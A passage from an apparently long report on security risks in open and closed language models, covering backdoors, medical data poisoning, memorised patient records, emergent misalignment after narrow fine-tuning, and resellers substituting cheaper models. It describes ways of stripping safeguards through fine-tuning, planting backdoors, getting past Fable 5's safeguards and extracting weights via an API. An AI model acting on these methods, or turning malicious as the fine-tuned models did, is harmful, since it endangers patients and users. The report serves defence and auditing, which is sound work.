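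Filtering the original training data has worked better for some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which removing documents on biological threats greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject, and the reduction lasted through a good deal of later training. Filtering doesn't seem to work for behaviors such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Even when filtering removes knowledge, a model can still use that knowledge if someone supplies a textbook in the prompt.

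Safeguards are easier to protect against accidental loss than against deliberate removal, because nobody is trying to defeat the protection. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested pruning some of a model's weights before fine-tuning the model on Dolly. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.036 after fine-tuning with pruning and 0.300 without it. The benefit was much smaller for the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.153 with pruning and 0.224 without it. RefusalGuard, a fine-tuning method that tries to preserve the model's internal signals for refusal, also kept far more of the safeguards than ordinary LoRA, while the model learned mathematics nearly as well. Methods like these help only if the person doing the fine-tuning adopts them or starts from a base model that already includes them.

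### Why a fix to the base does not reach its derivatives

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for every user. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

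Derivatives make the problem worse, because a corrected base is a new set of weights, and publishing it does not change models already built from the old set. If Meta fixed a weakness in Llama, the Meditron team would have to repeat its medical training on the new version. The hospital's supplier would then have to retrain its adapter, since an adapter fits only the exact weights it was trained with, and another party would have to quantize the result. If any of them had lost interest, closed down or not heard about the fix, it would not reach that party's model or any model built from it.

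Nobody could warn them all, either. On Hugging Face, a developer can look up the derivatives that name its model as their base, but publishers fill in that field themselves and often leave it blank, as Meditron's did. Private copies don't appear at all. Researchers have worked out parts of the lineage by comparing models' weights, which could help a hub find public derivatives of a faulty model. The scanner warnings discussed earlier can also miss derivatives, because a flag on a base model doesn't automatically appear on the models made from it.

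The user of a derivative can sometimes repair it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that restores some of a fine-tuned model's refusals without further training. It is meant for organisations deciding whether to use, block or patch a published model whose supplier has not fully explained how it was made. Such a patch can address a known weakness in the safeguards, but it might not affect an inherited backdoor or memorised text.

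### Fine-tuning through a closed provider

The provider of a closed model can examine a customer's training data before fine-tuning, test the fine-tuned model afterwards and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If the provider fixes the base model and still has the customer's data, it could also repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version.

Screening fine-tuning data for openly harmful content, as OpenAI's service does, catches the obvious cases. It would not flag Alpaca or a set of mathematics problems, though fine-tuning on either can weaken safeguards. People can also disguise harmful examples. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, and Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to insert the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor described earlier.

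Testing the finished model is a better check because it doesn't depend on recognising bad data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that receives the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. Its checks include whether the new model still refuses harmful requests and whether it gives harmful answers to innocent ones. The second check matters because training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated questions.

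The customer gets this oversight but depends on the provider's schedule for retiring models. When the provider retires the base model, the fine-tuned version normally becomes unavailable too, and the customer has to train and test a replacement. Customers also can't confirm for themselves which of these checks the provider carried out.

### Which tests to repeat

A fault found in a base model is a good reason to suspect the models fine-tuned from it, but a test the base model passed is much weaker evidence that they would pass too, because later training may have undone what the test measured.

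| Test of the base | If the base failed | If the base passed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Expect the derivative to do no better | Repeat after every training run |
| Known jailbreaks and other adversarial inputs | Try the same attacks on the derivative | Repeat, and include attacks published since |
| Scan for backdoors | Treat the derivative as suspect | Repeat, since anyone who trained it later could have added one |
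| Recitation of memorised text | Assume the derivative can recite it too | Test for text from the fine-tuning data |
| Accuracy at the user's task | Test the derivative, which may have improved | Test the derivative, which may have got worse |

The user can still rely on the history of the base model (who trained it, on what data and up to what date) because later training adds to that history but cannot change it.

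The way a test detects refusals affects its result. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help" misses refusals by fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes their style. The paper instead uses a separate language model to judge responses to 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. The harmless prompts show whether a model is so cautious that it refuses ordinary questions, which is also a fault, for example when a doctor asks about overdoses.

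The hospital should run its tests on the exact quantized copy, chat template and settings it will use, because each can change the answers. If it also runs the tests on the original Llama and on Meditron, it can see which step weakened the safeguards and which supplier to ask.

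## Domain-specific models

A model built for medicine, law or security can have any of the flaws described so far. Specialising makes some of them more likely or more harmful, and often means that fewer people can notice them.

A domain-specific model's training data is usually a small collection from a few sources, so one bad source makes up a larger share of it. The data may also be private. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* mentions publicly available models, such as GatorTron, that researchers trained on patients' records after removing identifying details.

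Many outsiders test a popular general model, and some publish what they find. An adapter for discharge letters may have a single customer and a supplier with no security staff, so few people may test it. Outsiders who want to examine a specialised model often have little access to its training data or code. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) compared six earlier medical models and found that only two had released their medical training data and none had released the code for generating synthetic examples.

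Errors also matter more when people act on the answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model scored about 90% on its own, but the doctors who used it were no more accurate than those who didn't, and tended to consider fewer possible diagnoses. They evidently did not just copy its answers, but a wrong suggestion could still keep a doctor from thinking of the correct diagnosis.

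### Medical misinformation in training data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) tested how much false text it takes to make a model give dangerous medical answers. Artsi and colleagues report that replacing 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation increased harmful answers by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them. They do not specify whether this means 4.8 percentage points or a relative increase, which could be much smaller. About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, where an attacker could have planted false claims.

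The poisoned models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, where a few wrong answers barely change the score. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, two of which concern the drug the attacker lied about. If the model gets both wrong, its score drops by 0.2 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves a score of 80% by more than one point.

Other studies have found the same weakness. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. *SCOUT* (2025) reports on three small medical classifiers that gave the right answer about 90% to 92% of the time, even though their backdoors worked in 95% to 100% of attempts. The paper's defence reduced the backdoors' success rate to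 between 25% and 44%, which is still far too high for hospital use.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers, instead of its training data, against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as those between drugs and diseases. The method caught 91.9% of harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of warnings that were correct, so these figures imply roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. The check doesn't need access to the weights, so a hospital could also use it with a closed model. It can catch accidental errors as well as planted ones, but would probably miss an answer that leaves out an important warning without stating anything false.

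*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that models that read documents while they work often face a more pressing risk from instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note than from poisoning. An attacker who can get the model to read a document does not need to influence its training.

### How private records leak from a model

Fine-tuning a model on a note that says a patient has HIV can make that text more probable in two ways. The model may learn which symptoms and drugs usually go with HIV, or it may memorise that this particular patient has it. An attacker can exploit memorisation by giving the model some facts about a person and asking it to continue, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to several candidate answers.

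Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured the danger on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights. They trained it further with three passes over 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. Then they gave it varying amounts of information about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing patients with a diagnosis from those without it. Guessing would give 0.50.

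| What the attacker knows about the patient | Abortion | HIV | Average of six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same, with the name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, with the name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice location | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| The same appointment details and the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

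Most of the increase comes from adding the appointment details, which a billing clerk, a relative or anyone who sees a reminder email might know. Given those details, the model copied at least one passage of 30 or more tokens from the patient's own notes in 96% of cases and drew on 2.8 different notes on average. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the average AUROC was only about 0.52, so the model was relying on memorized records rather than making inferences from age and sex.

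When the model's output indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was correct 98% of the time, but about half the patients in that test had had one. Among all the patients in the training data, the share was about 8%. With the same error rates, the model would be correct roughly 80% of the time for that larger group, which is still accurate enough to do serious harm.

Stock phrases such as "negative for chest pain" made up 36% of the copied tokens, so the copying was less serious than it sounds. Ronaghi and colleagues also chose conditions that favour leakage. They left names in the notes, included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model before any training as a chat assistant. Removing names should help, though details of job, location and family can still identify a patient.

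Clinical notes also encourage memorisation because doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so the same private detail may appear many times. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction rises sharply once a detail has appeared often enough, but that the number of repetitions needed varies widely between models and even between training runs. A supplier therefore cannot rely on a fixed limit on repetitions, though removing duplicates should lower the risk.

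### What reduces leakage, and at what cost

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that memorisation keeps growing long after a model has stopped improving on examples outside its training data, levelling off only after about ten times as many passes through the data. Small datasets and high learning rates increase memorisation. Stopping training when performance on those outside examples peaks removes much of the leakage without reducing accuracy. It helps least with rare details, such as one patient's phone number, because they have little effect on the average error that determines when to stop.

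Their own method, also called TRAP, deals with those details by comparing two models. The developer splits the records into halves, trains a reference model on one half, and then trains the model that people will use on the other. For each token *x* in the second half, the method computes

*A* = log *p*(*x* | earlier text) − log *p*ᵣ(*x* | earlier text),

where *p* is the probability from the model in training and *p*ᵣ is the probability from the reference. Both models can learn that diabetic patients often take insulin, so *A* stays small for that kind of knowledge. Only one of them has seen a given patient's phone number, so *A* grows as the model memorises it. Training then adds a penalty of *w* · max(0, *A* − *ε*), with *w* setting its strength and *ε* the advantage it tolerates.

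If *A* stays below *ε* for every token of a detail *L* tokens long, the model is at most *e*^(*Lε*) times as likely as the reference to produce it. For a phone number of six tokens and an *ε* of 0.5, this limit is about 20 times. A number the reference would produce once in a billion attempts would still be extremely unlikely to appear.

In tests on student essays and clinical cases, TRAP reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. Differential privacy, an older method that limits how much any one record can influence the weights, lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. However, differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that covers even attacks not yet invented, whereas the evidence for TRAP comes from particular tests.

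TRAP has drawbacks. The developer has to train a second model, the reference, and then use up to a third more computing to train the main model, which learns from only half the records. The developer also has to keep each patient's notes in the same half. If the same detail appears in both halves, the reference model memorises it too and the penalty no longer works.

A hospital can avoid much of this by not training the model on patient records. The model can instead look up a patient's notes when a doctor asks about them, after the software checks that the doctor is allowed to see them. Model weights have no such permissions, so a clerk with access to a model trained on the notes might extract diagnoses that the records system would not show the clerk. Looking up notes does expose the model to any instructions hidden in them, but the hospital can control that risk more directly.

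### Narrow training with wider effects

Specialised training can also change how a model behaves outside its field. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

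Their control experiments help explain the effect. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it. *Emergent Misalignment*, the group's original paper, had already reported that models trained on the same insecure code did not show it either when the user in the training examples had asked for such code, for example to teach a security class. The flawed code alone therefore seems not to be enough to cause the effect. One explanation, supported by later studies of the models' internal signals, is that training on covertly harmful answers strengthens a general tendency towards harmful behaviour.

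Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. Those datasets were wrong on purpose, so the results are not a reason to suspect every medical or financial model. In one follow-up study, at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, and further training on a small number of good examples reduced it considerably. A set of discharge letters with occasional mistakes would fall far below that threshold, though the threshold may differ for other models and subjects.

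There is less evidence about bad data that people wrote in earnest, because most of the experiments used text that was at least partly synthetic. Betley and colleagues mention one experiment in which training on incorrect human-written data did produce broad misalignment, but the model also became incoherent, which makes the result harder to interpret. For now, a supplier who trains on accurate professional records has little reason to expect broad misalignment. A supplier who trains on unfiltered advice from web forums, or on attack code with the explanations removed, should test for it.

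The refusal tests discussed earlier may not reveal the misalignment, because models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests. Testers also need to ask harmless questions on many subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the misalignment shows up more on some questions than on others, so a short list of questions could easily miss it.

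### A model for security work

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B shows how a large company's documentation can help users of a specialised model. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) states that Cisco built the model on Llama 3.1 and trained it further on a curated collection of cybersecurity text. Cisco published separate reports for two later versions, one that follows instructions and one that reasons before it answers. A user can therefore tell which version a test result belongs to, which was impossible with the hospital's copy of Meditron.

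The documentation cannot fill gaps in what is known about the base model, Llama 3.1, whose training data Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues list as undisclosed. However carefully Cisco chose its security texts, its model also depends on a much larger body of training text that Cisco's customers and other outsiders cannot inspect.

The same security knowledge can serve attackers and defenders. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) says the model is for security practitioners, students and others. One test in these reports involves classifying software vulnerabilities, which helps a defender decide what to fix and could help an attacker decide what to exploit. Because the model's weights are open, the developer cannot cut off a criminal's access to it.

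How much a domain-specific model helps an attacker depends on what else is available. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), the specialised reasoning model scored 69.1% on a multiple-choice test about cyber threats, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general open-weight model about nine times its size, scored 69.2%. This suggests that specialisation mainly makes existing knowledge available in a model that is cheaper to run. But multiple-choice questions do not measure whether a model can carry out an attack, so these scores cannot establish how dangerous the specialised model is.

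### The case for specialised models

Small size is an advantage for defenders. A quantized model with 8 billion weights fits on a good laptop, so a security team can use it to analyse a break-in without sending passwords and network plans to another company. Running the model locally protects the text users type in, but does not stop the model from revealing its training data to people inside the organisation.

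In its first report, Cisco says that its security model Foundation-Sec-8B matches GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model, on certain security tasks. This is useful to teams that do those tasks, but it does not show that the model can replace the best closed models. Cisco's results are therefore more modest than its claim that its security models combine the control of open source with the performance of proprietary systems, "eliminating the traditional trade-offs".

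Specialised training does not always make a model better, even in its own field. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite earlier work in which biomedical models often failed to beat their general base models on unseen medical data. In their own tests, medical training raised the average score of Apertus-70B, a fully open model, from 47.2% to 53.8% on a group of medical benchmarks. A buyer should still test the specialised model and its base model on the same cases, because a specialised version that is no better adds another supplier to trust without any benefit.

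The strongest argument for specialisation is that a narrow task is easier to test, though how easy it is depends more on the task than on the model. Artsi and colleagues describe a system based on GPT-4, a general model, that converted medication descriptions into a standard format and got more than 90% exactly right. In another study, GPT-4 had to supply billing codes from a range of more than 27,000 and was right between 34% and 50% of the time, depending on the type of code.

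If the hospital uses its model only to extract medications from discharge letters, it can have pharmacists check the results on 3,000 letters. If they find no serious errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of letters, as long as future letters resemble those in the test. No comparable test could cover every medical question a doctor might ask. The hospital can also have its software reject anything that is not a drug and dose from an approved list. A backdoor could then no longer run a command or reveal another patient's note, but it could still cause the model to choose the wrong drug, so a pharmacist would have to keep checking the output.

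## What the user of a closed model takes on trust

If the hospital rented a closed model instead of running its adapted copy of Meditron, it would no longer have to worry about pickle files, re-registered account names or a doctored chat template in a download. It would also lose most of the checks described so far, because they require the model's files. It would know about the training data only what the provider chose to publish, and it could not be certain that the model it was using today was the one it tested last month.

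### What happens to the text a user sends

Requests to a closed model travel over an encrypted connection, but the provider normally has to decrypt them before the model can process them. The provider can then store the text, show it to staff who look for misuse, or add it to training data. Business contracts usually rule out training on the customer's text, while the terms for personal accounts often allow it. If a doctor pastes a discharge letter into a personal account, any protections the hospital negotiated therefore don't apply.

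The hospital can't check that the provider deletes its text, and sometimes the law prevents the provider from deleting it. From May to late September 2025, a US court order in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI required the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, whose text it did not store. An agreement not to store text is therefore safer than a promise to delete it after 30 days.

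A company that relays requests to the provider can usually read them too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading models without documenting how they obtain it. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. The services still appeared in the code of 187 research papers, many by authors in countries where the models' developers do not sell access.

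### How the model behind a name can change

A customer's program requests a model by name, and the provider's software selects which weights to run. Some names are aliases, which the provider can move to a newer version just as the owner of a repository can move the label "main". Others include a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and providers generally intend these to stay fixed. A dated name is the nearest equivalent to pinning, but it is weaker than a commit identifier because it isn't computed from the files, so the customer has to trust the provider that it still refers to the same weights.

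The provider can also change the answers without retraining the model, by altering its hidden instructions, its filters or the number of bits it stores for each weight. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that block requests they classify as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the service sends a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A program that ignored the notice would mix answers from two models. Anthropic tightened one of these filters before restoring the model after a suspension, and said that the filter would now flag harmless coding requests more often. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse, but they could not tell whether the filter or the weights had changed.

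A dishonest provider has a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a company that advertises a Llama model with 70 billion weights and serves one with 8 billion, though it notes that substitution can also be unintentional. The provider can use the substitute for only some requests. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run and handles 30% of requests, the provider saves 24% of its running costs, and most of the answers a customer checks will still come from the advertised model.

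### Testing which model answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two honest answers to one prompt can differ, and a tester has to compare many of them. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference copy. It then scores the similarity *k* of each pair of answers, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and combines the averages:

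MMD² = average *k*(reference, reference) + average *k*(service, service) − 2 × average *k*(reference, service).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero if the same model wrote both sets, because the three averages are then about equal. It rises if the service's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the reference's. The tester flags the service if the MMD is larger than chance would normally produce between two samples from one model.

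The researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses that programs send requests to) where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Although they accepted weights stored at either full or 16-bit precision, 11 of the 31 differed from what Meta had published. Some were further from Meta's weights than a completely different language model would have been. Heavier quantization or a bug in the host's software can also change the answers, so a difference is not necessarily fraud. The test is cheap enough for any customer, as it costs under two cents for the least expensive endpoint.

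It worked because Llama's weights are public, which let the researchers run their own reference copy. With a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own service. A customer can use it to check a reseller but has no independent reference for checking the developer.

Zhang and colleagues requested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each of three popular resellers, known as shadow APIs. They tested each endpoint with a fingerprinting tool, which sends selected questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Two services advertised as offering GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4, an open model with 9 billion weights.

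Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like cheating. In these, the tool identified a larger or newer model than the one requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller would rarely gain from that. The tool may have made mistakes, or the reseller may have sent several names to one model for convenience. When Zhang and colleagues tried the tool on endpoints they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the mismatches are probably real, though the trial covered only six set-ups. The equality test missed about 19% of substitutions in the same trial.

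The most alarming result for a hospital is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's own service but about 37% through all three resellers. The fingerprints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash each time. Each reseller's answers matched Google's on almost exactly the same share of questions, just under 50%. This suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or setting, but the study could not establish one. A substitute model can also score almost as well as the real one. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores 42.93% on a test of advanced science, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. A customer who checked only that score would have accepted the substitute, so it makes sense to test both the model's identity and its performance on the customer's own task.

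Partial substitution is harder to detect, because a test that tolerates honest differences in settings may tolerate a few foreign answers as well. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each response by how surprising it would be coming from the claimed model:

*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *s* is the surprisal of the response (minus the logarithm of its probability), and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation for the claimed model's own responses. An honest change of settings shifts the scores of the whole batch together, while a substitute adds individual responses that remain unusual at any setting for randomness. Other tests, adjusted to allow for the same honest settings, could not detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers in a sample of 200. The method needs the claimed model's probabilities, which again favours open weights.

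For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares a service's tool choices with those of a reference, and the customer needs to see only these choices. Suppose the reference picks a web search over a calculator in 80% of attempts at a task, and the suspect service does so in 60%. The test squares the difference for each tool and adds the results, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, then does the same across many tasks. With 100 attempts on each side, a gap of 20 points is about three times what chance typically produces.

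A provider that recognises test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to make this harder by asking the service each question only once, so that the test looks more like ordinary traffic. As *DiFR* (2025) describes the method, the tester generates about 100 answers to the same question with a local copy of the genuine model and checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so if its answers keep ranking near one end, the models differ.

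A hospital that rents a model directly from its developer can at least save the answers from its original tests and repeat the questions every month. This would reveal many changes, but not their cause, and it would not cover requests made between tests.

### Losing access

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. These export controls took effect immediately, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

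The company later said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after customers had been without it for 19 days. By comparison, a contract promising 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model. It says companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model may have been especially exposed, and suggests they check aliases, routing and fallback behaviour. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, but only customers who had already tested it would have known whether it could do the job.

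Commercial disputes can have the same effect. SpaceX completed its purchase of the coding company Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

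The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and to add its newest ones. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections around the use of the models' outputs, but neither company has explained what these are.

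Cursor's customers had no part in that contract, yet spent three months not knowing whether they would have to change models. The disruption would have been limited. Cursor's chief executive put the share of customers using OpenAI's models at only about 5%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), and developers could have kept using the models through their own OpenAI accounts. European law would probably not have helped those who were affected. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers only when they want to leave a provider, not when the provider cuts them off, and that nobody has ruled on whether the rules cover model APIs at all.

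Anthropic, like OpenAI, has cut off a rival's product. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, it restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. A customer choosing a product built on someone else's model might therefore ask who could buy the product's maker.

When a closed model disappears, it is usually because the provider has retired it to free computers for newer ones. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, but users of consumer products may get none. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Sixty days is enough to change the model's name in a program, but possibly not enough for a hospital to repeat its safety tests and have pharmacists review several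 thousand letters. Users can prepare by keeping a second model tested and ready, preferably one that the same company or government could not withdraw at the same time.

### Why the owner has to guard the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything that a user of an open-weight model can, including developing attacks in private, and can then use those attacks on the provider's customers. The provider has no way to retrieve the stolen weights, even if it changes its passwords after the break-in.

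In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level should stop attackers with roughly the resources listed for it in the table.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
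| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

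Developers' public statements only partly follow this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had introduced protections against criminal groups and most insiders, but not against the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders, which is closest to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels. It recommended that the industry adopt SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but it didn't claim that Google had reached those levels. Outsiders can't easily verify either company's security, partly because publishing the details would help attackers.

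One of Anthropic's measures is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Because weights are very large, this gives defenders time to react. Copying one terabyte takes less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second.

### Copying a model through its answers

Somebody who cannot steal the weights may still learn a good deal by asking questions. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several commercial models exactly, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers, *x*, by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

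*scores* = *Wx*.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model computes every list of scores from only *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. An attacker who collects more than *h* of these lists can therefore work out *h* and then *W*, the matrix that turns those numbers into scores, except for an unknown change of coordinates. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, but it recovered only one of many layers, which is not enough to run a copy.

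The attack relied on services that revealed probabilities and let users adjust them. OpenAI and Google later restricted these features. Such restrictions also hamper honest customers, because several of the tests for substitution work better with probabilities than with text alone.

Developers now usually copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on the other model's answers. According to Engadget, Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. AI Central reports that he called the practice an industry standard.

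Several developers described much larger campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. The accusers compete with the companies they named, and outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how much the copied answers improved anyone's model.

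Distillation does not copy weights, so the distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, and it won't contain the original's memorised text unless that text appeared in the answers. This makes it less useful than stolen weights for planning an attack on the original provider's customers. But distillation is easier than theft, because the copier only needs the answers that the service sells.

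### What a provider can offer instead of the weights

A contract can name a dated version of the model, forbid the provider to store the customer's text, and require it to report break-ins and give notice before changing or retiring the model. If the provider breaks these terms, the hospital has a claim, but it can act on that claim only if someone discovers the violation.

Independent audits help with that. In a SOC 2 audit, a common type for online services, an accounting firm examines whether a company's security controls worked as described, often over several months. The hospital should check that the audit covers the service it rents, because a company can have only some of its products audited. Such an audit covers matters like who can read customers' data, but it does not normally look for backdoors in the weights or harmful examples in the training data.

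Outside evaluators can test the model itself. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is more persuasive than the company's opinion alone, but customers are reading the company's summary of the center's finding. Developers publish many such results in system cards. These results apply to the version the evaluators tested, and customers still have to trust that the service runs that version.

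Attested hardware could close that gap. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's program checks the signature and sends its text only if the hash is the expected one. Apple uses a similar system for AI requests that its phones cannot handle themselves, and publishes the server software so researchers can inspect it. For a closed model, an evaluator could publish the hash of the weights it tested, and the hospital could then check that the same weights were answering its doctors.

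The hospital would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the physical security of the data centre. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the provider always has but outsiders rarely do.

Recomputing a sample of answers would not depend on the processor. *DiFR* proposes that the provider and the checker share the random seed used to pick the model's words. Anyone with the weights can then rerun a request and should get nearly the same answer, with small differences due to rounding. The hospital does not have a closed model's weights, but an auditor could be given them under a confidentiality agreement and could check requests that the hospital had chosen without telling the provider in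 advance.

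## Whether open or closed models are more secure

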